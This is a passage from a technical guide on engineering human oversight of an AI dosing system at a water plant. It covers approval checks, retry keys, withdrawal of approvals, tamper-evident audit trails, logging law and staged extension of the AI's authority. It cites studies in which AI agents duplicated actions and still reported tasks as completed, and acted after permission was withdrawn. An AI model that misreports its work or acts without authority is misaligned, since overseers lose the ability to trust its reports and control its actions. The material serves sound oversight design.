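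| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions, listed conditions | Hazards stopped outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 100% | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| New version of the record | 80% | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Relevant facts only | 0% | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The last column shows the drawback of a more precise guard. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list of relevant facts did not cover, including an expired approval. The guard that checked only the listed facts let all five through. The cruder guards stopped three because those hazards happened to change the record. The researchers also chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so 80 per cent isn't a forecast for any real system.

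At the water plant, a guard that rejected commands whenever anything had changed since approval would block nearly all of them, because the probes produce new readings every few minutes. Engineers should instead list the conditions on which a dose depends. For this dose, they might be a flow within 10 per cent of 100,000 litres an hour, a chlorine level between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L, two probes that agree and an approval that is still valid. The 10:20 command fails the flow condition, so the reviewer gets a new proposal.

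The list will probably have gaps, so the plant should also keep a short expiry time. It has only a few dose changes a day to review, so it can tolerate some unnecessary rejections. A system with thousands of actions an hour has more reason to use a precise list.

The check also has to happen at the same moment as the action. In the study, when the facts changed between the check and the action, a program that did the two in separate steps acted unsafely 45.5 per cent of the time, the same rate as a program with no check. When the changes came at random times, the separate check failed in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts, so ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. At the plant, the safest place for the final comparison is inside the pump controller.

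When the system refuses an action, it should report which fact has changed. After a block, the small AI models in the study retried the same unsafe action 48.2 per cent of the time when the system told them only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated reading. They retried it 1.6 per cent of the time when the system told them which condition had failed and showed them its current value.

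### Retries that must not act twice

Suppose the adapter sends the command to add 40 grams an hour and gets no reply. The command may never have run, it may still be on its way, or it may have run without the result showing yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that these three situations can look identical from outside.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to every attempt at the same action. The receiving system records the label and carries out each labelled action at most once. The table applies Liu and colleagues' comparison to the chlorine pump.

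| What happened to the first command | Resend with the same key | Resend with a new key | Don't resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran and never will | +40 g/h | +40 g/h | No change |
| It is still on its way | +40 g/h | +80 g/h | +40 g/h |
| It ran, but the result doesn't show yet | +40 g/h | +80 g/h | +40 g/h |

Only the first column is right in every row. A retry without the original key is justified only if the adapter has proof that the first attempt had no effect and cannot take effect later.

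Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well checking whether an action has already run before retrying it prevents duplicates. In 25,930 simulated runs, AI agents billed customers, sent emails and deployed software while Li introduced network faults. When an action had run and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56 per cent. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74 per cent. The agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, so their reports would rarely have alerted anyone to the error.

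Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent follows a rule that always finishes the job within 10 minutes if the first request is lost. The agent must then resend within 10 minutes. Now suppose the first request isn't lost but takes 15 minutes to arrive. For the first 10 minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so it resends, and both requests eventually take effect. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't yet have the information to tell the two cases apart.

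Waiting longer works only if the delay has a known limit. With delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours, agents that waited an hour before checking completed the action exactly once in 84 per cent of runs, which took about 50 minutes on average. When software automatically attached keys to every action, the figure was 94 per cent and runs took 1.5 minutes. In the main comparison, making keys available for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent.

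The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. In the tests with delayed requests, agents resent an action with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. Software should therefore choose the key and keep it for any retry. Liu and colleagues found that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained a wrong one labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models used the correct key every time.

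Engineers also have to make sure that a late retry gets the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time period. If software recalculated that key for a retry in the next period, it would get a different key and lose the protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive theirs from the approval record, which stays the same however late the retry comes.

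If an old pump controller doesn't support keys, the plant could make it discard any command more than 60 seconds old, which sets the known limit that Li's proof requires. The adapter can then wait 60 seconds, plus an allowance for clock differences, and read the pump's setting. If the setting hasn't changed, the first command didn't take effect and no longer can, so a retry is safe as long as the facts behind the approval still hold.

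Another option is to replace "add 40 grams an hour" with "set the extra feed to 40 grams an hour", which does no harm if repeated. A delayed copy could still undo a later change, so the command also needs an expiry time.

### Actions that half complete

Suppose the plant has two chlorine pumps, and the reviewer approves an extra 20 grams an hour from each. The first pump confirms the change and the second doesn't respond. If the system records the action as done, the water gets half the approved increase. If it records the action as failed and retries it, the first pump may add another 20 grams an hour.

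The system therefore has to track each part separately. Deng and colleagues recommend a ledger of pending work that lists every approved action until there is evidence of its effect. In Li's tests, agents handling an interrupted batch created duplicates in 25 per cent of runs. The rate fell to zero when the receiving service used a key to resume the batch where it had stopped.

Completing the rest of the change still requires a fresh check. If the flow has halved in the meantime, the approval for the second pump is stale, even though the first pump has already been changed. The reviewer must then decide whether to keep the first change or reverse it.

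Reversing an action doesn't erase what it did. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the customer gets a refund. When an action has several parts, designers should put them in an order that leaves the plant safe if the action stops after any of them. To switch from one chlorine supply to another, for example, the plant could start the second pump at a low rate before stopping the first, so that the water never goes without chlorine.

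### Withdrawing an approval

At 10:10, while the command is stuck, the reviewer might notice the falling flow and withdraw the approval. The withdrawal has to reach the component that controls the pump. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, a user approved a bank transfer and then sent a message withdrawing it and approving another. The framework, Agno, carried out the old transfer before it processed the message in all four runs where the user had first approved the transfer.

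Hospitals have had the same trouble with prescriptions. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) covers 49,129 prescriptions for drugs such as opioids that doctors at a US health system had stopped. Staff originally had to phone, fax or message the pharmacy to cancel a prescription. The health system then introduced CancelRx, which sends the cancellation along the same electronic route as the prescription. Just before the change, only about 30 per cent of stopped prescriptions were also stopped in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours. The paper estimates an immediate rise of 77.7 percentage points. That can't be exact, because it would bring the total above 100 per cent, but the improvement was clearly large and lasted for the year of follow-up.

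A check that the equipment and the command are unchanged won't detect that approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro had AI agents fix software bugs and publish the results, and withdrew permission to publish after the agents had read that permission. When the publishing service checked only the files, three leading models published without permission in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission at the moment of publication, it refused every time. In 11 of the 12 runs with this check, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed.

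Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps but is less reliable. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval or changed a fact it was based on while agents were working. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without authority in 25 of 36 runs when it received no notice and in 1 of 36 when it did. For Gemma 4, a smaller model, a notice reduced the number from 34 to 10. Some notices came too late, after the agent had sent the command.

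The service must check that a single approval meets all the conditions. Suppose one reviewer approves the extra 40 grams an hour for the full flow. After the flow halves, a second reviewer approves the same extra for the new flow and then withdraws that approval. A service that checked each condition separately could wrongly allow the action, because the first approval is still valid and the second was for this dose at the present flow, even though no valid approval covers the action.

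Withdrawing an approval can't always stop the pump immediately if the approvals and the pump are on separate systems. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use permit for one exact action. The approval system issues the permit shortly before the action, and the equipment uses it up as it acts. If the permit lasts 60 seconds and each clock may be wrong by 1 second, the pump could act up to 62 seconds after the approval system issued the permit, even if the reviewer withdrew the approval in between. A shorter permit reduces that risk but is more likely to expire before a slow network delivers it.

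The reviewer also needs to know whether the withdrawal arrived in time. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes a method for controlling electrical equipment. The method has a separate cancel command and ends every command sequence with a termination message. At the water plant, the reply to a withdrawal should state either that the adapter has blocked the command or that the pump has already changed. If the pump has changed, the reviewer has to approve a new command to lower the dose.

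## What the audit trail records and at what moment

If a reviewer withdraws an approval at about the moment the pump changes the dose, someone may later need to know which happened first. A list of approvals wouldn't show that, so the audit trail needs entries from the approval screen, the pump and everything in between.

The international draft standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log as a series of entries, each of which can hold a time, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. One dose change produces several entries, so they also need a shared action number. Without it, an investigator would have to guess which approval belonged to which pump command.

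### The full record of one dose change

This is how the trail could record the plant's 14:00 dose change as action 0417, if the reviewer has to enter a figure before seeing the model's.

| Field | Action 0417 | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 13:59:00: both probes 2.0 mg/L, flow 100,000 litres an hour, water 21°C, forecast 24°C | Shows whether the model had a wrong reading |
| Model and settings | Dose model 3.2, settings file 18, a digital fingerprint of each | Shows whether anyone had changed the AI component |
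| Output | 14:00:05: add 40 grams an hour, expected rise 0.4 mg/L | Preserves the proposal as it was before any edits |
| Limits checked | 14:00:06: second probe 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, limit 4.0, passed | Shows which limit and which probe the check used |
| What the reviewer saw | 14:00:10: forecast and both probe readings. 14:02:20: the proposal, after the reviewer had entered a rise of 0.4 | Shows whether the reviewer could have spotted a fault |
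| Decision | 14:03:10: reviewer 12 approved without changes, hand test 2.0 mg/L. Valid until 14:08 if flow stays within 10 per cent, chlorine stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and the probes agree | Shows who authorised what, and for which conditions |
| Command sent | 14:03:58: about to set extra feed to 40 grams an hour. 14:04:01: pump confirms 40 | Shows whether the pump received what the reviewer approved |
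| Measured effect | 14:20:00: both probes 2.4 mg/L | Shows whether the water changed as expected |

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists much of this, as well as the settings of any safety filters. A model's name alone doesn't identify it, because a vendor or an engineer can change the model or its settings and keep the name. The limit check's entry similarly needs the actual numbers. If engineers later change the limit, an entry that read only "passed" wouldn't show an investigator which limit had applied.

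The audit trail should record what the reviewer saw, which designers may be tempted to leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate, oversee and correct the work. Suppose the reviewer in the dirty-probe example had skipped the hand test and approved the bad proposal. If the screen displayed both probes' readings, 1.2 and 2.0 mg/L, the reviewer overlooked a warning. If it displayed only the model's 1.2, the screen's designer was at fault. The entry "approved at 14:03" would be the same in both cases.

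The trail also has to record when something expected doesn't happen. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European standards body CEN, counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event. Under this definition, a reading of 2.0 mg/L at 14:20 would be an event even though the water had not changed. So would a missing message from the model, which is supposed to report even when it proposes nothing.

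### One entry before the action and one after

The commit adapter, the program that sends approved commands to the pump, writes one entry in the audit trail just before it sends the pump command and another when the pump replies. Without the first entry, a power cut at 14:03:59 could leave the plant with a changed dose and no record of it. The second entry confirms that the command reached the pump.

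With both entries, engineers can narrow down a failure by looking at which one is missing.

| Entries in the trail | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval but no intention | The approval expired, or the software lost it after a pause | Tell the reviewer that the dose has not changed, and make a new proposal |
| Intention but no result | The command never left, is still on its way, or ran without the reply getting through | Resend with the same key if the approval still holds |
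| Intention and result but no effect | The chlorine tank is empty, a pipe is blocked or a probe is faulty | Test the water by hand |
| Result or effect but no intention | Something can reach the pump without using the adapter, or the trail has lost an entry | Switch to the fallback controller until someone finds out which |

These conclusions depend on the trail being complete. An entry is safe only once it is on permanent storage, because computers often hold new data in memory first, where a power cut erases it. Entries can also be lost when several programs write to the log at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that its log for AI agents was complete when entries arrived one at a time, but lost 9.7 per cent of records with two programs writing at once, 21.9 per cent with four and 31.3 per cent with eight.

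Action 0417 has eight timed entries after the readings. If a log lost 21.9 per cent of entries at random, only about 14 per cent of such actions would keep all eight (0.781⁸). The plant's log would normally lose far fewer, because the plant's components rarely write at the same instant. But simultaneous writes are most likely in an emergency, when the alarms, the monitor and the pumps are all recording events.

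Jing fixed the fault by making the programs take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk before moving on. The log then lost no entries with up to eight programs writing to it, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. A plant with a few dose changes a day can easily tolerate that delay. Jing also found that the software for reading the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so a separate check has to count them.

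### When the record cannot be written

Suppose the log's disk is full when the reviewer approves the extra 40 grams an hour. The adapter can't write its first entry, so it should not send the command. Keeping the old dose for an hour does little harm. An unrecorded change could do more harm, because the next shift might see the same forecast and approve the same increase again. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) takes a similar approach for companies' AI agents, allowing an action only if every control that applies to it has confirmed its part.

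The same rule would be dangerous for the independent monitor. Its switching point of 3.5 mg/L leaves only the 10 minutes needed for detection and response. If the monitor waited another 5 minutes while someone cleared a full disk, chlorine could reach 4.0 + 0.05 × 5 = 4.25 mg/L. That would be much more harmful than a missing entry, so the monitor should switch to the fallback controller first and record the switch when it can.

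An attacker could exploit this exception by disabling the log and calling every action an emergency, which would leave no trace. The plant can prevent most of this by fixing the list of exempt actions in advance. Only the monitor and the fallback controller should be able to use the exemption, and only to keep the water within its limits or to put the pump on its fixed setting. The AI component should have no exempt actions. The pump controller can also keep its last few hundred actions in its memory and copy them to the trail later, marked as late.

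An approved dose cut while chlorine is rising is a harder case, because the cut protects people but the situation is not yet an emergency. It would be better for the plant to switch to the fallback controller as soon as the log fails than for the adapter to hold the cut and rely on the monitor to step in at 3.5 mg/L, because the fallback can lower the dose without the model.

Some systems cannot wait so easily. If a self-driving car's recorder fails on a motorway, stopping in the lane would probably be more dangerous than driving on without a record. The car should drive to a safe place to park and should not start another trip. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures, and gives a full log memory as an example.

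### Making changes to the trail visible

A person who made a mistake may want to edit the audit trail afterwards, and so may an intruder. Tallam cites an old computer security principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, that a system should reliably record any compromise it cannot prevent. The record is reliable only if people can detect later changes to it.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The digital fingerprints in the plant's record are hashes. Changing one character of the data produces a very different hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

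A hash chain links each entry to the one before. If *r*(*n*) is entry number *n*, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then:

*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1) ‖ *r*(*n*))

The chain starts from an agreed value, *h*(0). It works like this:

1. The system hashes the starting value together with entry 1, which gives *h*(1).
2. It hashes *h*(1) together with entry 2, which gives *h*(2), and so on.
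3. Someone later changes entry 2 so that a rise of 0.4 mg/L reads 0.3.
4. An auditor recalculates the chain. The new *h*(2) doesn't match the stored one, and neither does any hash after it.

A hash chain catches a forger who changes an entry without updating the hashes that follow it. But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate those hashes in seconds, and the altered chain will pass the auditor's test. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier because the shorter chain is still valid.

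The plant therefore has to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the forger's control, such as the regulator or another water company. The recipient can't read the entries from the hash but can compare it with the log at any time. If the plant sends a hash every midnight, a forger can still rewrite up to a day of entries without being caught. Sending one every hour reduces that to an hour.

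Checking a chain can be slow. To prove that an early entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 entries, the plant would have to supply every later entry, which is about two years of readings from its two probes, each read every 2 minutes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. For 1,048,576 entries, this takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The outside party holds the root.

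To prove that action 0417's decision is in the log, the plant supplies that entry and 20 hashes, one for each round. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first supplied hash in the right order and hashes the pair, then repeats this with each remaining hash. After 20 rounds, the auditor should have the same root as the outside party. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, which helps when those entries contain private information.

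### False and missing entries

Hashes can show that someone has changed an entry since the outside party received the root, but not whether the entry was correct when it was recorded. In the dirty-probe example, the trail would preserve a reading of 1.2 mg/L when the true level was 2.0. If one reviewer had used another's login, the trail would preserve the wrong name.

Hashes also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If each component numbers its own entries, a gap between the adapter's entries 41 and 43 shows that entry 42 is missing from the trail. But numbering cannot reveal an event if the component never wrote an entry for it, because there is no gap in the numbers.

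The only reliable way to find gaps or errors in the trail is to compare it with an independent measurement. For example, if the trail accounts for 5.0 kilograms of chlorine in a day but the tank is 5.6 kilograms lighter, either a change at the plant went unrecorded or the pump delivers more than its setting. A technician should visit the plant in either case.

### Clocks and the order of events

Inaccurate clocks can make a working system look faulty. If the pump controller's clock runs 2 minutes slow, its confirmation of action 0417 will show the time 14:02:01, more than a minute before the approval at 14:03:10. An investigator could conclude that the pump acted without permission.

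If two clocks may each be wrong by up to 1 second, events recorded less than 2 seconds apart could have happened in either order. The plant should therefore set its clocks from a common source and record each clock's error. The ISO/IEC draft calls for developers to justify how accurate their timestamps are and recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible. It also calls for a way to identify the time zone, which avoids confusion when the clocks go back in autumn and 01:30 happens twice.

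Hashes can establish the order of events without a clock. If the adapter includes the hash of the reviewer's decision in its own first entry, the decision must have existed before the adapter wrote that entry. This works between any two components that exchange messages, but not when a reviewer withdraws an approval just as the pump's dose changes, because neither event depends on the other. In that case, the adapter needs to record the order in which it received the withdrawal and the dose command.

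### Keeping the recorder out of the AI component's reach

The AI component should be able to add entries to the trail but not change or delete them. It also shouldn't be the only source of information about its own actions, because in Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action usually reported the task as completed. Entries about a command should come from the adapter that sent it and the pump that received it.

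CISA recommends one-way transfer for data that leaves a plant's control network, and this also suits an audit trail. Entries go out to a separate machine, and nobody can use the link to get into the control network. But a one-way link can't confirm that an entry arrived, and the adapter needs that confirmation before it acts. The adapter can therefore write each entry to a protected log inside the control network, wait for confirmation and then act, while a copy goes out over the one-way link.

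The second copy of the log should have its own power supply and its own administrator. If both copies are on the AI component's server, a single crash can stop the model and destroy the record of why it stopped. The person who runs the model shouldn't be able to delete either copy.

### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and TechTarget lists this reasoning among the things to log. It can help an investigator find a mistake to look into, for example if an agent that adjusts pump schedules wrote that the night tariff starts at 22:00 when it starts at 23:00.

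The model's written reasoning is part of its output and may not describe what determined the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A log may therefore contain little or nothing about the step that went wrong. Alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The trail should store the reasoning with the model's other output, separate from measurements such as the pump's setting.

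An investigator can test an explanation by rerunning the same model with one input changed. If the proposal stays the same after the investigator corrects the tariff, the wrong tariff probably wasn't the cause. This test requires the exact model, settings and inputs, which is another reason to record them. It also requires several runs because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build some randomness into language models. That randomness also means a later run may not reproduce the original output, so the plant has to keep it.

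Predictive models like the one at the waterworks produce no written reasoning. CISA suggests trying tools that explain such models' decisions but calls it an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial plants. The same problem arises in cars when a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Japan warned regulators in an October 2026 paper that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a model's behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

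### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives December 2027 as the earliest date the duty applies.

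Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

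Six months is short for the water plant, because if it deleted the records of a July heatwave in January, engineers could not compare them with the next summer's. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft goes further than the Act and requires logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

CEN's draft also explains that traceability under the Act means the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than reconstructing an accident. A dosing model could meet both conditions while adding too much chlorine because of a dirty probe, so a plant that records only what the Act requires may be unable to explain such a failure.

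Neither standard is final. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that by June 2026 the ISO/IEC document had reached its final draft and the CEN document had gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, also lists the European version of the ISO/IEC standard as a final draft. Smith explains that the ISO/IEC document supplies the technical content and the CEN document connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Until then, the drafts are useful as checklists but have no special legal force.

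The rules for automated driving are more specific about what to record. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved global regulations that require every automated vehicle to carry a data storage system. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, one of the texts, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

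The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these rules, describes two types of recording. The vehicle stores the time of events such as switching the automated system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state. It also stores a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed correction to the draft regulation, would require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after. To capture the earlier images, the recorder must film continuously and overwrite footage that isn't needed.

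Recording only on a trigger saves a lot of storage, but it can miss harm that doesn't involve a crash. A robotaxi that stops at a junction and blocks an ambulance may not trigger the detailed recording. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK raised the related question of what a vehicle should record after it has brought itself to a safer state.

### Privacy, cost and size

More complete records also expose more about people. The EU rules on EUR-Lex for crash recorders in ordinary cars and vans exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the data. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator can't identify the crash from the data alone. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise for automated vehicles. The vehicle's display must show that someone has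 switched the system on or off, but data protection rules restrict who can see the times.

The water plant's trail can likewise identify the reviewer as number 12, with a separate file under stricter access linking the number to a name. An engineer who studies dosing errors doesn't need the name, but an accident investigator can ask for it.

Deleting personal data from a hash chain is a problem because an auditor needs every entry to recalculate the later hashes. If the plant instead hashes each entry first and builds the chain from those hashes, it can delete an entry but keep its hash, and the auditor can still check the chain. Each entry should include a long random number, which the plant deletes along with it. Otherwise someone could recover a deleted entry by hashing likely ones, such as "reviewer 12 approved", until one matched the remaining hash.

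Storage costs little for a plant like this. Its two probes produce 525,600 readings a year, which take up about 53 megabytes at 100 bytes each. Video and the long documents that AI agents read take up far more. A car that drives 8 hours a day and keeps 14 seconds of images stores about one two-thousandth of what its cameras capture. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow the AI system. It also says that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, so cutting the log early to save money is risky. One compromise in the draft is to log more often when something looks wrong, for example during a cyberattack.

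A log can also grow too large to search quickly. Jing's system searched the log each time it checked an approval, and with 50,000 lines it took 164 milliseconds to find a recent one. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to less than 1 millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, because the software had to read the whole file.

People need even more help than software to find the entries that matter. Five dose changes a day, with eight entries each, produce 40 entries, which a supervisor can read in a few minutes. Those entries would be hard to find among the probes' 1,440 daily readings. The plant should keep the readings in a separate file and record a fingerprint of each day's file in the main trail. The supervisor can then read the 40 entries and open the readings only when an action looks wrong.

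## In what order to build the parts and extend the AI's authority

A supervisor's daily list of dose changes is useful even before a plant has an AI model, because it shows how the operators and the old dosing rule perform without one. The plant will have this list when the model is installed only if its engineers build the list first.

No study seems to have directly compared build orders, for example by installing the same parts in a different order at similar plants. Any argument for a particular order therefore rests on how the parts depend on each other and on established engineering practice.

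### Three build orders

The table compares three orders for the example water plant. In the last column, chlorine rises to 3.4 mg/L one night in the third week, and an engineer has to find out why.

| Build order | What engineers can test early | What they will probably redo | What the engineer lacks in week three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, oversight later | The model's forecasts, on past data and then live | The model's link to the pump, and the habits of staff who have worked without a gate | The model's inputs and proposals, and any record of who agreed to them |
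| Record and gates first, model last | The record, gate and fallback, using doses from the old rule | The approval screen and thresholds, once the model's errors are known | Only details that nobody thought to record |
| All parts together | The connections between parts, with simple stand-ins for unfinished ones | Any part whose neighbour changes | A period with the new record and gate but no model, so any new part could be the cause |

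A good reason to build the model first is that the company saves the cost of a gate if the model's forecasts turn out no better than the old rule. But engineers can find this out from past readings, without connecting the model to a pump, so it is a poor reason to give the model control early.

Building all the parts together is probably quickest, but they can share a mistake. If one team puts the same wrong maximum rate of change into the limit check, the monitor and the tests, every test will pass. The National Academies recommend that a separate team handle verification and decide for itself what test data to collect. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement is a sign that the requirements are right.

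If the plant builds the record and gates first, it can send the old rule's dose changes through the new gate for a month. Reviewers get practice, engineers find faults such as lost approvals, and the plant gets a baseline. However, the model starts later, and reviewers spend a month on approvals that add little safety.

Published advice leans towards this order. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) draws on more than 1,200 resources to produce a guide for organisations adopting AI. The guide places logging in the development stage, followed by controls on what the system can do, then testing, a decision on whether to go ahead, and deployment. It collects recommendations, so it isn't evidence that other orders turn out worse.

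### What has to come first

Engineers can't decide which dose changes need approval until they know what harm a dose change can do, so they need to analyse hazards and set limits before they design the approval gates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional sequence for critical systems, in which engineers first describe the environment and what the system must do in it, then analyse the hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. They specify how the system will work only after completing these steps.

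The engineers have to repeat the sequence because a safeguard can create a new hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which engineers add to deal with one hazard but which can itself fail. At the water plant, an approval gate could delay a necessary cut in the dose for too long, so the engineers have to return to the hazard list after designing the gate.

A record has to exist before a trial, because nobody can judge a proposal without knowing which readings the model had and how the water changed afterwards. The fallback has to work before the model can change a dose, or the monitor will have nothing to switch to. The example plant's fallback is the old dosing rule, which has run the plant for years, so its engineers mainly need to test switching to it.

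Machine learning changes the work within this sequence because, as the National Academies point out, a learned component's specification is its training data instead of a written document. In the approach they describe, the team first lists the situations the system will meet, which for the plant might include a heatwave, a storm, a low flow and a dirty probe. For each one, the team decides how accurate the model must be and how much data that will take. Good average accuracy isn't enough, because training tends to give up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones.

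Each learned component also needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs and a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. If the dosing model gives a 99 per cent prediction range for the next hour's chlorine level, the level should fall inside that range 99 per cent of the time. Testers must also check whether the component relies on shortcuts, as one system did when it used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

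Some of this work can't be finished before launch. Engineers can test a detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check beforehand whether those resemble the ones that will appear in use. The build plan therefore needs people and money to collect new cases and retrain after launch.

### Gates in the wrong place

The best objection to building approval gates first is that nobody yet knows how the model will fail. Engineers who expect large dosing errors might require approval only for large changes, then find that the model's typical error is a series of small changes during storms. Reviewers would spend their time on harmless proposals while harmful ones took effect without review.

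Some checks, such as the one against the 4.0 mg/L limit, belong in the same place whatever the model does. The rest should be provisional, with thresholds that engineers can change without rebuilding the gate. Engineers can then run the gate itself in shadow mode, where it records which proposals it would have stopped but lets them all through.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested an automated check on an AI agent's output in this way. On its first live run, the check raised a false alarm about repeated text, which was a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the rule that same day. The check then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm.

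Live trials can also reveal faults in the model that would change where the gates should go. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades for AI agents that control robots, first in an isolated test environment and then in shadow mode. On average, each round found 48 problems in isolation and another 25 only in shadow mode. The isolated tests missed every case in which the software became unstable when retrying a failed action, because the instability depended on live timing.

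The objection therefore justifies delaying the final placement of the gates, but not giving the model control without gates. The plant can first build the record while developing the model on past data, draft the gates from the hazard list, and settle their placement after the shadow trial.

### Five stages of authority

CISA and its partners advise testing an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. More realistic tests follow, still away from the live plant but with real hardware connected, such as a pump controller. They advise moving the system into production for further testing only after enough of these tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar sequence and adds that full deployment should wait until the team has tested its monitoring and its rollback to the previous version.

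For the water plant, these steps could become five stages. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Evidence to collect | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline test.** The model works on past readings and in a simulator | Hazard list, limits, and data kept out of training | Errors in each situation, such as a heatwave or a dirty probe | Poor results in any one situation, even if the average is good |
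| **Shadow mode.** The model gets live readings, and its proposals go only into the record | Working record, one-way data feed | Forecasts against measured levels, and proposals the limit check would refuse | Forecasts wrong by more than 0.3 mg/L for a day |
| **Advice.** An operator sees the proposal and enters any dose by hand | Trained reviewers, gates settled after the shadow trial | How the proposals change operators' decisions, and how many planted errors they catch | Operators miss too many planted errors |
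| **Approved action.** Software sends approved doses to the pump | Tested fallback and monitor, and a dummy pump that obeys both approvals and rejections | Predicted against actual effect of each dose | A dose without an approval, a gap in the record, or a switch to the fallback that the model caused |
| **Limited independent action.** The model makes changes of up to 0.1 mg/L alone, with a total of 0.3 between approvals | Enough trials for the failure rate the plant has chosen | A random sample of changes, which a person reviews afterwards | An unsafe change in the sample, or river water warmer than any in the training data |

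A model that loses authority returns to the last stage whose conditions still hold. If the record has a gap, the model can't run, even in shadow mode, until someone repairs the record. A changed model must also requalify for its authority, though some of the old evidence may still count.

A vendor's results from another plant can help at the offline stage but can't replace the later stages. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A dosing model that is safe at a plant with a slow pump may be dangerous at one with a fast pump.

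The AI's authority should also be extended one type of action at a time. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, built a gate for AI agents that sorts their commands into 33 classes by consequence. An agent can earn the right to act without approval in 20 of them. The other 13 have such severe consequences that they require approval however clean the agent's record is. At the waterworks, changing the target chlorine level could be one of these actions.

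### What shadow mode leaves out

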